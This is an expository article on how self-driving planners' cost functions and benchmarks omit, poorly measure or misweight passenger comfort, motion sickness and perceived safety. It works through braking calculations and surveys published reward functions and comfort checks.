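# Unstated Passenger Preferences in Automated Driving Objectives

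## What a self-driving car's planner optimises and what passengers leave unsaid

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. It compares possible motions using an objective, a formula that scores each motion on things such as travel time and crash risk. Passengers care about those things too, but they also want a smooth ride that does not make them sick, feels safe and suits their taste in driving, and they seldom say so when they get in. An objective is incomplete if it omits one of these preferences, measures it poorly or gives it the wrong weight. Checking for this requires both reading the formula and measuring how passengers feel.

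### How the planner chooses a motion

*Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (Elsner, 2018) divides planning into finding a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and computing the trajectory, which is the exact path and the speed along it. Most of what a passenger feels comes from the trajectory, which the planner recomputes continually during a drive.

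In each round, the planner typically uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users to predict where they will go. It generates candidate trajectories, scores them with the objective, and sends the first part of the best one to the steering, throttle and brakes. It then repeats the process with new measurements, because other road users may not have moved as predicted. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, built such a planner for a simulated three-lane highway. It plans ten seconds ahead in quarter-second steps and carries out only the first command before planning again.

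Many recent planners choose from a finite set of candidate trajectories, either stored in advance or generated on the spot. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring can only rank these candidates, so if none is good, the car still drives a bad one. A jerky ride therefore does not by itself prove that the objective is at fault.

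### A simple objective, written out

Engineers often write the objective as a weighted sum. A basic version, with a lower total being better, looks like this:

$$J = w_T\,T + w_C\,C + w_R\,R + w_A\int a^2\,dt + w_J\int \dot a^2\,dt$$

Each of the five things it measures is an attribute:

- $T$ is travel time. Without it, or some other reward for progress, the cheapest motion would often be to stay parked.
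- $C$ is collision risk. Mo and colleagues compute theirs from the time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. The cost is zero above five seconds and grows with the square of the shortfall below that.
- $R$ counts rule violations, such as metres per second over the speed limit.
- $\int a^2\,dt$ adds up squared acceleration over the trajectory. Squaring makes braking count the same as speeding up, and makes one hard push cost more than several mild ones.
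- $\int \dot a^2\,dt$ does the same for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Each $w$ is a weight that sets how much one attribute counts against the others. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h. Braking steadily at 2 m/s², it needs about 48 metres and 6.9 seconds to stop. If it holds its speed for half that distance and then brakes at 4 m/s², it reaches the same line about 1.7 seconds sooner, but its squared-acceleration term doubles from 28 to 56. Leaving the other terms aside, the gentle stop scores better only if $w_A$ is more than a sixteenth of $w_T$. The right ratio between the two weights depends on how much people dislike the harder braking compared with losing under two seconds. Somebody has to find that out or guess, because it can't be worked out from the road.

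Weights are also hard to interpret without their units. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) weights collision at 2.5 and speeding at 0.8, but with scales of half a metre and 1 m/s respectively. Changing a scale would shift the trade-off just as changing a weight would.

The formula includes acceleration and jerk as measurable proxies for what people care about. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists "passenger experience" as an attribute separate from progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. The paper notes that an objective which rewards progress and ignores passenger experience may produce high acceleration and jerk. It discusses reward functions, which a learning system tries to maximise, but the same points apply to cost functions because multiplying a cost by −1 turns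 it into a reward.

### Limits, penalties and learned scores

Some requirements are hard constraints, which are kept outside the sum. A hard constraint rules out a motion whatever its score, while a soft cost only makes it less attractive. The usual constraints, according to Elsner, are that the trajectory must obey the vehicle's dynamics and keep the car's outline in free space, and engineers can add speed limits and other traffic rules. Mo and colleagues cap braking at 4.0 m/s² and sideways acceleration at 2.2 m/s², but their collision term is soft, so a large enough gain elsewhere could in principle outweigh it. They therefore add a separate supervisor that checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and modifies the command if the check fails. It intervened in 1.621% of the frames in their learning runs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes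 a similar safeguard in the company's driverless cars, where a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

Hard limits exclude the worst motions but do little else to account for passengers' preferences. If the only limit is a cap of 2.2 m/s², a turn at 2.1 m/s² scores the same as one at 1.0 m/s², though most passengers would prefer the gentler turn. Soft costs are needed to capture these finer distinctions.

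Engineers can write the formula for those costs by hand or train a neural network to do the scoring, and *MeanFuser* (2026) cites planners of both sorts. Even with a trained network, engineers still have to choose which attributes to score. The scorers that Xu and colleagues discuss learn to imitate a reference score for safety, progress and comfort, and a preference missing from the reference will most likely be missing from the learned score too. Xu and colleagues also add an explicit penalty for exceeding standard comfort limits, because the network estimates comfort only coarsely.

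Waymo's approach relies less on a written formula. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, and a second model, the Critic, that evaluates its behaviour. The company's 2026 post adds that engineers tune the Critic to assess, among other things, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels. Neither post gives weights for smoothness or comfort. Another approach is to estimate the weights from passengers' own driving or their reactions to a ride.

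### What the body feels

Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, in metres per second squared (m/s²), and it covers turning as well as speeding up and braking. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³. When a driver brakes steadily for a traffic light, passengers lean into their seat belts with a constant force because there is acceleration but almost no jerk. If the driver keeps the same pressure on the pedal until the wheels stop, the force vanishes at once and everyone's head rocks back. Practised drivers reduce this jerk by easing off the pedal in the last metre.

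The direction of acceleration also matters. Braking is longitudinal (along the direction of travel), a lane change is mostly lateral (sideways), and a rough road shakes people vertically. Suppose a car moves 3.6 metres sideways, one lane's width, with its lateral acceleration following a single smooth wave, first one way and then the other. If the move takes $T$ seconds, the acceleration peaks at $2\pi \times 3.6/T^2$, which is 0.9 m/s² for a five-second move. Shortening the move to three seconds raises the peak to 2.5 m/s², above the limit in Mo's planner, and increases peak jerk nearly fivefold, from 1.1 to 5.3 m/s³.

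Frequency is the number of back-and-forth cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). The five-second lane change is one cycle, so its frequency is 0.2 Hz. The review *Moving in a Moving World* reports that the motions that make people sick in road vehicles are horizontal and below 0.5 Hz. Vertical motion in cars is sizeable only between 1 and 2 Hz and does not appear to cause sickness. Ordinary braking and steering therefore fall in the range that causes sickness. One lane change will not make anyone ill, but an hour in city traffic includes many such movements.

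*Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives* observes that the horizontal motions are also the ones planning can influence most. Vertical shaking comes largely from the road surface, although a car can slow down for a bump.

### Four kinds of preference

The most familiar preference that passengers leave unsaid is bodily comfort, meaning how pushes, jolts and vibration feel as they happen. Acceleration and jerk are reasonable first proxies for it, but they are worse proxies for motion sickness, which builds up over a ride. Mo and colleagues argue that acceleration at a single instant cannot in general represent motion sickness, so their planner continually updates a prediction of the passenger's symptoms on the Motion Illness Symptoms Classification (MISC), a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting).

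Perceived safety is how safe the passenger feels, which can differ from the measured risk of a crash. Elsner explains that a computer reacts much faster than a person, so it may choose a trajectory close to an obstacle that is safe for the system but that no human could drive safely. The passenger judges the distance to the obstacle by human standards and becomes anxious. A planner can allow for this by penalising closeness to obstacles more than safety requires.

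Driving style covers a vehicle's habitual speeds, gaps, accelerations and lane positions, and people often describe it as defensive or aggressive. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* that no single style is generally accepted for automated cars, and that passengers can feel insecure even when the driving is technically safe if the style does not match their own.

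Different kinds of discomfort can overlap. Late, hard braking can jolt passengers, add to their nausea, frighten them and strike them as bad driving all at once. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have not agreed on a definition of comfort and that designers of automated vehicles have treated it as an afterthought.

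Drivers never have to state these preferences. *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange, 2020) models a driver as continually comparing the current speed and distance with preferred ones and adjusting until they match. The preferred values are subjective judgements, since people are bad at estimating distances and speeds in absolute terms. Many passengers probably could not give their preferred following distance in metres even if asked.

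A human chauffeur fills much of the gap without instructions. The chauffeur feels the same jolts as the passenger, has roughly the same sense of a close call, and can hear the passenger gasp, so the passenger only has to give an address. Passengers' preferences become apparent when the driver fails to meet them, which happens often. In Ittner's online questionnaire, 88% of the 119 respondents reported discomfort as front-seat passengers. In follow-up interviews with 24 people, close following and fast driving stood out as causes. Human driving is therefore an imperfect standard for what passengers want, although it provides much that a formula may lack.

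### From driver to passenger

Automation turns the driver into a passenger, who has less control over the car and less warning of what it will do. *Beyond the Seat* (Makris, 2026), a doctoral thesis on ride comfort, links both changes to motion sickness, anxiety and worries about safety. Passengers can also read, rest or work, so the ride has to be smooth enough for those activities.

Passengers are uncomfortable partly because they lack information. In *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways* (2021), Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues trace discomfort to uncertainty about what the driver has noticed and to being unable to act. They tested three aids on a German autobahn with 19 people, most of whom would have called themselves uneasy passengers. The most effective aid was a strip of lights that showed how attentive the driver was. If the same holds for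 automated cars, some of the unease will depend on how much passengers can tell about what the software has detected, and the planner won't be able to remove all of it by choosing a different trajectory.

How losing control changes the speeds people will accept is less clear. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers video simulations and told half to imagine driving and half to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving chose faster speeds, but following distance, overtaking and the gaps they would accept in traffic did not differ significantly. Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018), in *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, found the opposite on a test track. Their participants, mostly students, sat in the passenger seat and either judged speeds the driver had picked or commanded the speed through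 gaming pedals. They took the curves more slowly when in command. Neither result is decisive, because Horswill and McKenna relied on imagination and the two tasks in Dow et al. measured different things, one a wish to slow down and the other the highest comfortable speed.

The evidence on anticipation is firmer. Drivers rarely get motion sick, whereas 46% of passengers do, according to *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness*. Being in control seems to protect people. *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness* describes an experiment by Rolnick and Lubow in which participants who controlled the motion of their heads reported less sickness than those who received the same motion passively.

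Kuiper, Bos and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing What's Coming*, isolated the effect of predictability on motion sickness. They moved 17 people back and forth on a sled for 15 minutes at a time under three conditions: regular timing and direction, varied directions, and varied pauses. Average sickness was significantly lower in the regular condition. All three conditions used the same blocks of motion at the same intensity, so the acceleration and jerk terms in the simple objective above would have been the same for each.

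## Why leaving a preference out of an objective changes the driving

An objective that ignores some aspect of the world "implicitly expresses indifference" to it, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). An objective built from acceleration and jerk, for example, is indifferent to predictability. The paper describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase and a detour takes longer.

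An objective that leaves out comfort is indifferent to it. If comfort competed with nothing in the objective, it might turn out good on some trips and bad on others. But comfort and travel time compete almost every time a car slows down, and Amodei and colleagues warn that an optimiser may accept a major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task.

### A car stopping at a line

Suppose a car moving at speed $v$ must stop within a distance $D$. The planner holds the speed, then brakes at a constant rate $a$ at the last moment that still lets the car stop in time. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds and covers $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so the whole approach lasts

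$$T = \frac{D - v^2/(2a)}{v} + \frac{v}{a} = \frac{D}{v} + \frac{v}{2a}.$$

Braking harder always shortens the time a car takes to reach its stopping point. If the objective counts only time, the planner brakes as hard as its limits allow. For a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 100 metres from its stopping point, braking at 4 m/s² instead of 1.2 m/s² saves about 4.4 seconds.

Now add a comfort cost, $w\int a^2\,dt$, with time keeping a weight of 1. The braking lasts $v/a$ seconds, so the integral comes to $av$ and the total cost is

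$$J(a) = \frac{D}{v} + \frac{v}{2a} + w\,a\,v.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = 1/\sqrt{2w}$. If the car has room to stop at that rate, the best braking rate depends only on $w$, not on speed or distance. A weight of about 0.35 gives 1.2 m/s², and a weight of about 0.03 gives 4 m/s². As $w$ approaches zero, the best rate keeps increasing until it reaches a hard constraint.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Time to stop (s) | $\int a^2\,dt$ | Total cost with $w = 0.35$ |
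|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.9 | 18 | 19.2 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 30 | 20.9 |
| 4.0 | 8.5 | 60 | 29.5 |
| 7.8 | 7.6 | 117 | 48.6 |

The acceleration in the last row is roughly the most that tyres can produce on dry asphalt, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.8. A planner that minimizes only time would go from 4 to 7.8 m/s² to save 0.9 seconds, even though this nearly doubles the squared-acceleration term.

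Even with the comfort term, how the car should brake depends on $w$, which someone has to choose. Choosing 0.35 means assuming that a passenger would accept arriving 0.35 seconds later to avoid one second of braking at 1 m/s².

### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the indifference argument. Its world has $L$ attributes, scaled so that more of each is better, and a person's utility $U$ rises with every one of them. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states $s$ of the world are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy utility that rises with only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and it changes the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint permits. The model assumes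 that $U$, $C$ and the proxy are continuous, but it assumes nothing about how the robot searches.

If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the braking example, comfort is the omitted attribute, and the same trade takes the planner's braking from 1.2 m/s² to its limit.

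A floor might be quite tolerable, so this alone doesn't prove harm. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, however low, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and are worth at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded) when the floors are ignored. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Given compactness, a low enough floor under an omitted attribute guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually takes utility down to $u$ or below.

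The proof reuses the small trade. On a compact set, the proxy reaches a maximum at some state. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further, if the floor allows it, and raise a counted one. This gives a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so the robot must end up outside the set, among the states worth less than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. Where compactness fails, they can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which utility keeps returning to at least $u$.

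The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Optimising a proxy that includes only two of these attributes eventually leaves utility lower than at the start, whichever two they are.

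### How much of it holds for a car

The braking example meets the theorem's conditions. Braking adds $v/(2a)$ seconds to the approach and $av$ units of discomfort. Their product is always $v^2/2$, so halving the extra time doubles the discomfort. If braking force had no limit, the planner would increase discomfort without bound to save at most the 6.25 seconds that braking at 1.2 m/s² adds.

In a real car, tyre grip and the brake actuators cap deceleration, and engineers often set a lower cap (4.0 m/s² in Mo's planner). Speed limits also restrict how much speed the car has to lose. Together, these constraints limit how uncomfortable a stop can be. With a cap of 4 m/s² and a true weight of 0.35, leaving comfort out makes each stop worse for the passenger by the equivalent of 10.3 seconds (the difference between the first and third rows of the table), which is the maximum under these constraints.

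In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth identifies this as the theorem's main weakness. In his example, the true utility is the sum of two features, neither of which can fall below zero. If both start at 2, maximising one drives the other to zero, but the total still rises from 4 to about 4.25. "The lower bound rescues us," he writes. If both start at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also points out that compactness rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. There is presumably a limit to how unpleasant a single stop can be, and if so, the theorem, read strictly, doesn't apply to it.

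Neth offers two replacement conditions, and these are easy to check for a car:

- Minimal Balance says that in the best possible state some omitted attribute is above its floor. The best stop in the example is at 1.2 m/s² and the floor is at 4, so the condition holds, and a planner that ignores comfort must miss the best stop.
- Actual Balance says that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that any state which puts it on the floor is worse than today. If today means a human driver who brakes at 2 m/s², this holds too, since the cost rises from 20.9 to 29.5. If today means having no ride at all, it probably fails, because a jerky trip still gets the passenger to work.

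The assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources is only partly true of driving. Larger gaps and gentler stops take time, but regular, predictable motion may require little or no trade-off. If so, omitting it from the objective leaves it to chance but does not push it to its minimum. The theorem also describes only the long run. This limitation matters less for a planner than for, say, an economic policy, because the planner finds the best of its candidate motions several times a second.

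I think it is fair to expect bounded losses here, and a result from the other direction supports that.

 

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of a misspecified objective have been benign and that designers can typically fix them. In their model, catastrophe requires an extremely capable agent, and limiting its capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes. A planner that controls steering, throttle and brakes for a few seconds at a time is far less capable than that. The harm it does is to make the ride worse, repeatedly. Over twenty stops at 4 m/s², a passenger would save about a minute and a half but endure extra discomfort as bad as losing nearly five minutes, not counting any nausea that builds up.

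Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing the attributes its proxy omits, and a cap on acceleration is a crude version of this. The other is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always covers what they currently care about most. Neth objects that such revision requires measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place. He finds it more realistic to stop optimising when things get worse, but somebody has to notice that they have, which is difficult when passengers dislike a ride and say nothing.

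### A ride as an incomplete contract

Economists studied this problem long before engineers did. A complete contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one. They can't think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe. The paper matches each reason to a similar one in reward design. All three apply to passenger comfort, most obviously the last, because a car has no direct sensor for nausea.

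Incomplete contracts between people still work because they carry implied terms. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase in the way, knowing that breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A taxi driver who brakes hard at every light likewise risks complaints and a poor rating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to interpret the norms that supply these missing terms.

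For passengers, that would solve only part of the problem. The paper distinguishes a community's norms from an individual's preferences. A norm against throwing passengers about would rule out stopping at 7.8 m/s² for an ordinary red light, but a designer couldn't infer from it whether this passenger prefers 1.2 or 2 m/s².

Economists also warn against rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where it is fairly easy to reward a fast, legal, crash-free trip but hard to reward accommodating other drivers, so designers may need to weaken the reward for speed. But if time is the only term in the braking formula, cutting its weight to a tenth changes nothing, because there is no other term to balance it. Weakening it helps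 only when the objective also has a comfort term, even a rough one.

### Missing attributes, poor proxies and wrong weights

Many driving objectives already penalise harsh motion. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists four studies with a jerk penalty and five with a term for braking. Engineers could fairly argue that if acceleration and jerk are in the formula, nothing is missing and a theorem about omitted attributes doesn't apply.

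That reply settles the case of the planner with $w = 0$. But an objective that includes comfort can still measure it by a poor proxy or give it the wrong weight. Finding either flaw takes evidence from passengers, whereas a missing attribute can be found by reading the formula.

Pass/fail comfort checks are a poor proxy for comfort. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines one that accepts any braking up to 4.05 m/s², so stops at 1.2 m/s² and 4 m/s² both pass. A planner that minimised time subject to this check would brake at 4.05 m/s², just as it would if the objective ignored comfort and braking were capped at that value. The paper tries continuous scores instead, including one equal to 1 minus the largest fraction of any limit that the trajectory uses. If braking uses the largest fraction, the stop at 1.2 m/s² scores 0.70 and the stop at 4 m/s² scores 0.01. *Comfortably Stuck*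 (2026) criticises a similar check in the Bench2Drive benchmark, with thresholds taken from human driving. Better thresholds, perhaps from laboratory measurements of discomfort, would still treat everything below them as equally comfortable.

Penalties can have the same fault. The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes a fixed penalty whenever acceleration exceeds 3 m/s² or jerk exceeds 5 m/s³. Leaving jerk aside, braking at 3 m/s² incurs no penalty. Above that threshold, if the penalty applies at each time step, braking harder reduces the total penalty because the car stops sooner. A stop from 15 m/s incurs the penalty for 3.75 seconds at 4 m/s² but only 2.5 seconds at 6 m/s². The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts squared jerk, which discourages sudden braking but does not penalize the steady part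 of a hard stop.

Even when every attribute is measured perfectly, designers must still choose how much weight to give each one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. It assumes that the possible states are bounded, which suits a car better than assuming that attributes can fall without limit. The paper proves that, for any state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, some objective that values every attribute will lead to a result no better for people than that state. In the braking example, a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.35 makes the planner brake at 4 m/s², even though the formula includes both time and comfort and both are measured exactly. The theorem shows that such objectives exist but, as Cross and colleagues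 acknowledge, it doesn't show how likely designers are to end up with one.

Published weights are not very reassuring on that point. During training, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* draws its comfort weight at random from between 0 and 0.0333 and its collision weight from between 0 and 3.

Crashes should count for far more than jolts, but that doesn't determine how much comfort should count relative to time. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (2025) weights comfort at 0.15 and progress at 0.9, and changing the reward weights barely affected its benchmark results. *Driving is a Game* interprets this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that engineers can't use the benchmark to learn which weight passengers would prefer. Knox and colleagues found that weights are commonly set by trial and error, which is only as good as the results used to judge each trial.

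A rough comfort weight is still much better than none. Because the best braking rate varies with $1/\sqrt{w}$, a weight four times too small only doubles the rate, from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s². Measured with the passenger's actual weight of 0.35, that error makes each stop worse by the equivalent of about 3.2 seconds, compared with 10.3 seconds when the objective leaves comfort out and the car brakes at the 4 m/s² cap.

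## What published driving objectives and benchmarks include and omit

Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, looking for missing attributes and other faults. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The 19 included every such paper they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and asked the researchers behind them for details the papers left out. The audit dates from 2021, so it describes an earlier generation of planners.

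### Eight checks on a reward function

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a fault. Failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
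| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained car misbehaves in a way the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one racing car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms charge for the same outcome, such as collisions and repairs | No count |
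| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the car drives acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem it set the software | 9 of 10 |

Shaping means rewarding habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking or staying in one lane. It can also make driving worse. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

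For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate this for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher in seven of them. In the reward published with the CARLA simulator, for example, each metre of progress adds 1 point, while collision damage, measured from 0 to 1, subtracts at most 0.00002 points. A crash ends the drive, but the car keeps the points it has already earned.

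The third check asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and $G$ is the total reward for a trip, the break-even point satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

In the paper's illustration, staying parked is worth −5, a successful trip 10 and a crash −10. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 0.25$, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has. One of the nine was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards.

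These results concern crashes, which every designer takes seriously. If trial and error produced collision weights this far off, there is little reason to trust the comfort weights it produced.

### How those rewards treated passengers

The audit's appendix lists all ten reward functions, and none of them contains jerk, though the audit doesn't count how many papers left passengers out. One, from a planner called LeTS-Drive, has a smoothness term that subtracts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second in which the car speeds up or slows down, however gently. Taken literally, the term subtracts 12.5 points for a stop from 15 m/s at 1.2 m/s² and less than 4 points for the same stop at 4 m/s², so it penalises the harsher stop less.

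Knox and colleagues give an example of passenger experience that even a good acceleration term would not capture. When a driver brakes later than a passenger would like, the passenger briefly wonders whether the driver has seen the hazard. The passenger feels this fear before the braking starts, even if the stop turns out to be safe.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" considers measuring passenger experience by averaging passengers' end-of-ride ratings, but self-reports are biased and constant surveys would annoy people. Whether a passenger uses the service again might be a better measure. To combine such a measure with the other attributes, the paper suggests converting everything into money. Some attributes are easier to price than one might expect, since the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, but the paper does not propose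 a price for a smooth ride.

### Whether later rewards do better

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers it covers had no comfort term. Some of these, including the CARLA paper, were also in the earlier audit, so the two surveys are not independent. But four of the nine came out in 2022 or 2023: one by Sharif and Marijan, and three from teams led by Wu, Wang and Karalakou.

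Where rewards did include comfort, they covered it in pieces:

- Six papers penalised high acceleration or deceleration. The review counts LeTS-Drive among them, although its penalty is the same for gentle and hard braking.
- Three penalised jerk (Wang and colleagues in 2019, Ye and colleagues in 2020, and Zhu and colleagues in 2020).
- Two penalised hard braking (Hu and colleagues in 2019, and Paleja and colleagues in 2023). Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this can conflict with safety, because a car sometimes has to brake hard.
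- Only Zhu and colleagues treated headway, the gap to the car in front, as a matter of comfort.
- Four penalised large steering angles or counter-steering.

The review describes no term for motion sickness, and its only comfort term that comes close to measuring perceived safety is headway. It praises a definition by Bellem and colleagues (2018) that combines right of way with acceleration and jerk in both horizontal directions, but found no reward that covered all of it. Later objectives have improved on the ten in the audit, mostly by adding acceleration and jerk. Mo's planner goes much further than anything in the review by predicting the passenger's sickness symptoms.

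Abouelazm and colleagues also explain why designers don't adopt the industry's comfort standard, ISO 2631-1. It evaluates vibration reaching the passenger's spine, and they say the result depends on the length of exposure and the passenger's age and height. An automated car may carry a different passenger every few minutes, or none, and designers can't run a user study on every journey. This is a good reason not to tailor the score to each occupant, but a weaker reason to avoid the standard altogether, because a designer could assume a typical passenger and switch the comfort term off when the car is empty.

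### Comfort in hand-written cost functions

Planners that minimise a hand-written cost function have included comfort since at least 2010. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler and colleagues, 2010) combines squared jerk with the duration of the manoeuvre and the car's final distance from its target path. *Trajectory Planning for Bertha* (Ziegler, Bender and colleagues, 2014) describes the planner of a Mercedes-Benz that drove itself about 100 km from Mannheim to Pforzheim. The planner's cost function penalised squared acceleration, squared jerk and squared yaw rate (how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis), as well as departures from the desired speed and from the middle of the available corridor.

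The doubt about these planners concerns their weights. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards learning-based planning* that a cost function representing human-like driving is hard to hand-craft, and that many studies depend on "tremendous engineering efforts" to fine-tune the result. Even when the tuning succeeds, the car drives like a person, which may not be how its passengers want to be driven.

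### How benchmarks score comfort

*When the Score Becomes the Target* points out that researchers increasingly use benchmark scores to train planners or choose trajectories. If a benchmark omits something, the planner's objective can therefore omit it too.

Many current comfort scores derive from nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In its main simulated test, where the planner's own decisions move the car, comfort has a weight of 2 out of 16. Progress and time to collision have 5 each, and obeying the speed limit has 4. Serious failures, such as hitting a pedestrian, set the whole score to zero. Comfort is pass or fail, while the progress score rises in proportion to distance covered, so failing comfort lowers the total as much as losing 40% of the progress score. Karnchanachari and colleagues say the weights reflect importance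 but report no passenger judgements used to set them.

*NuPlan* (2021), an early description of the benchmark, proposed measuring rider comfort by jerk, acceleration, steering rate and vehicle oscillation. The comfort check in nuPlan's documentation tests acceleration, jerk, yaw rate and yaw acceleration against fixed limits, and one violation fails the whole trajectory. It has no separate test for oscillation, so a car could sway gently from side to side for the entire test and still pass.

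The limits are loose. The three-second lane change described earlier peaks at 2.5 m/s² and 5.3 m/s³, well below the limits of 4.89 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 8.37 m/s³ for total jerk. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded scenes, uses a similar check. *When the Score Becomes the Target* found that planners failed it in only 0.14% of evaluations, so the check adds almost the same amount to every score.

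Like other pass/fail checks, the comfort score can also miss a change in jerk. The same paper used a modified nuPlan score to compare a planner called Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. In traffic that reacted to the car, the planner's overall score rose by 0.067 and its average peak longitudinal jerk rose by 0.206 m/s³, while its comfort score fell by only 0.009. The increase in jerk is small, and a passenger might not notice it.

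NAVSIM's second version has two comfort checks, each with a weight of 2 out of 16. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "history comfort". It joins the last 1.5 seconds of the human driver's motion to the planned trajectory and applies nuPlan's limits to the whole. This detects a jolt when the software takes over. A failure does not lower the score if the human driver failed the same check in that scene.

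The second, "extended comfort", compares each plan with the one before it. Where the two overlap in time, the root-mean-square difference must stay within 0.7 m/s² for acceleration and 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, with similar limits for yaw. This penalises large changes from one plan to the next, but not hard braking that is consistent across plans.

Extended comfort provides some of the best evidence that omissions matter. ReCogDrive, a planner that works from camera images, was trained with the first NAVSIM score as its reward, which has no term for consistency between plans or for lane keeping. The training raised the smaller ReCogDrive model's score on the first version by 4.2 points out of 100. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) then scored the model under the second version and found that the same training had lowered its result by 5.1 points, mostly because of lower scores for extended comfort and lane keeping.

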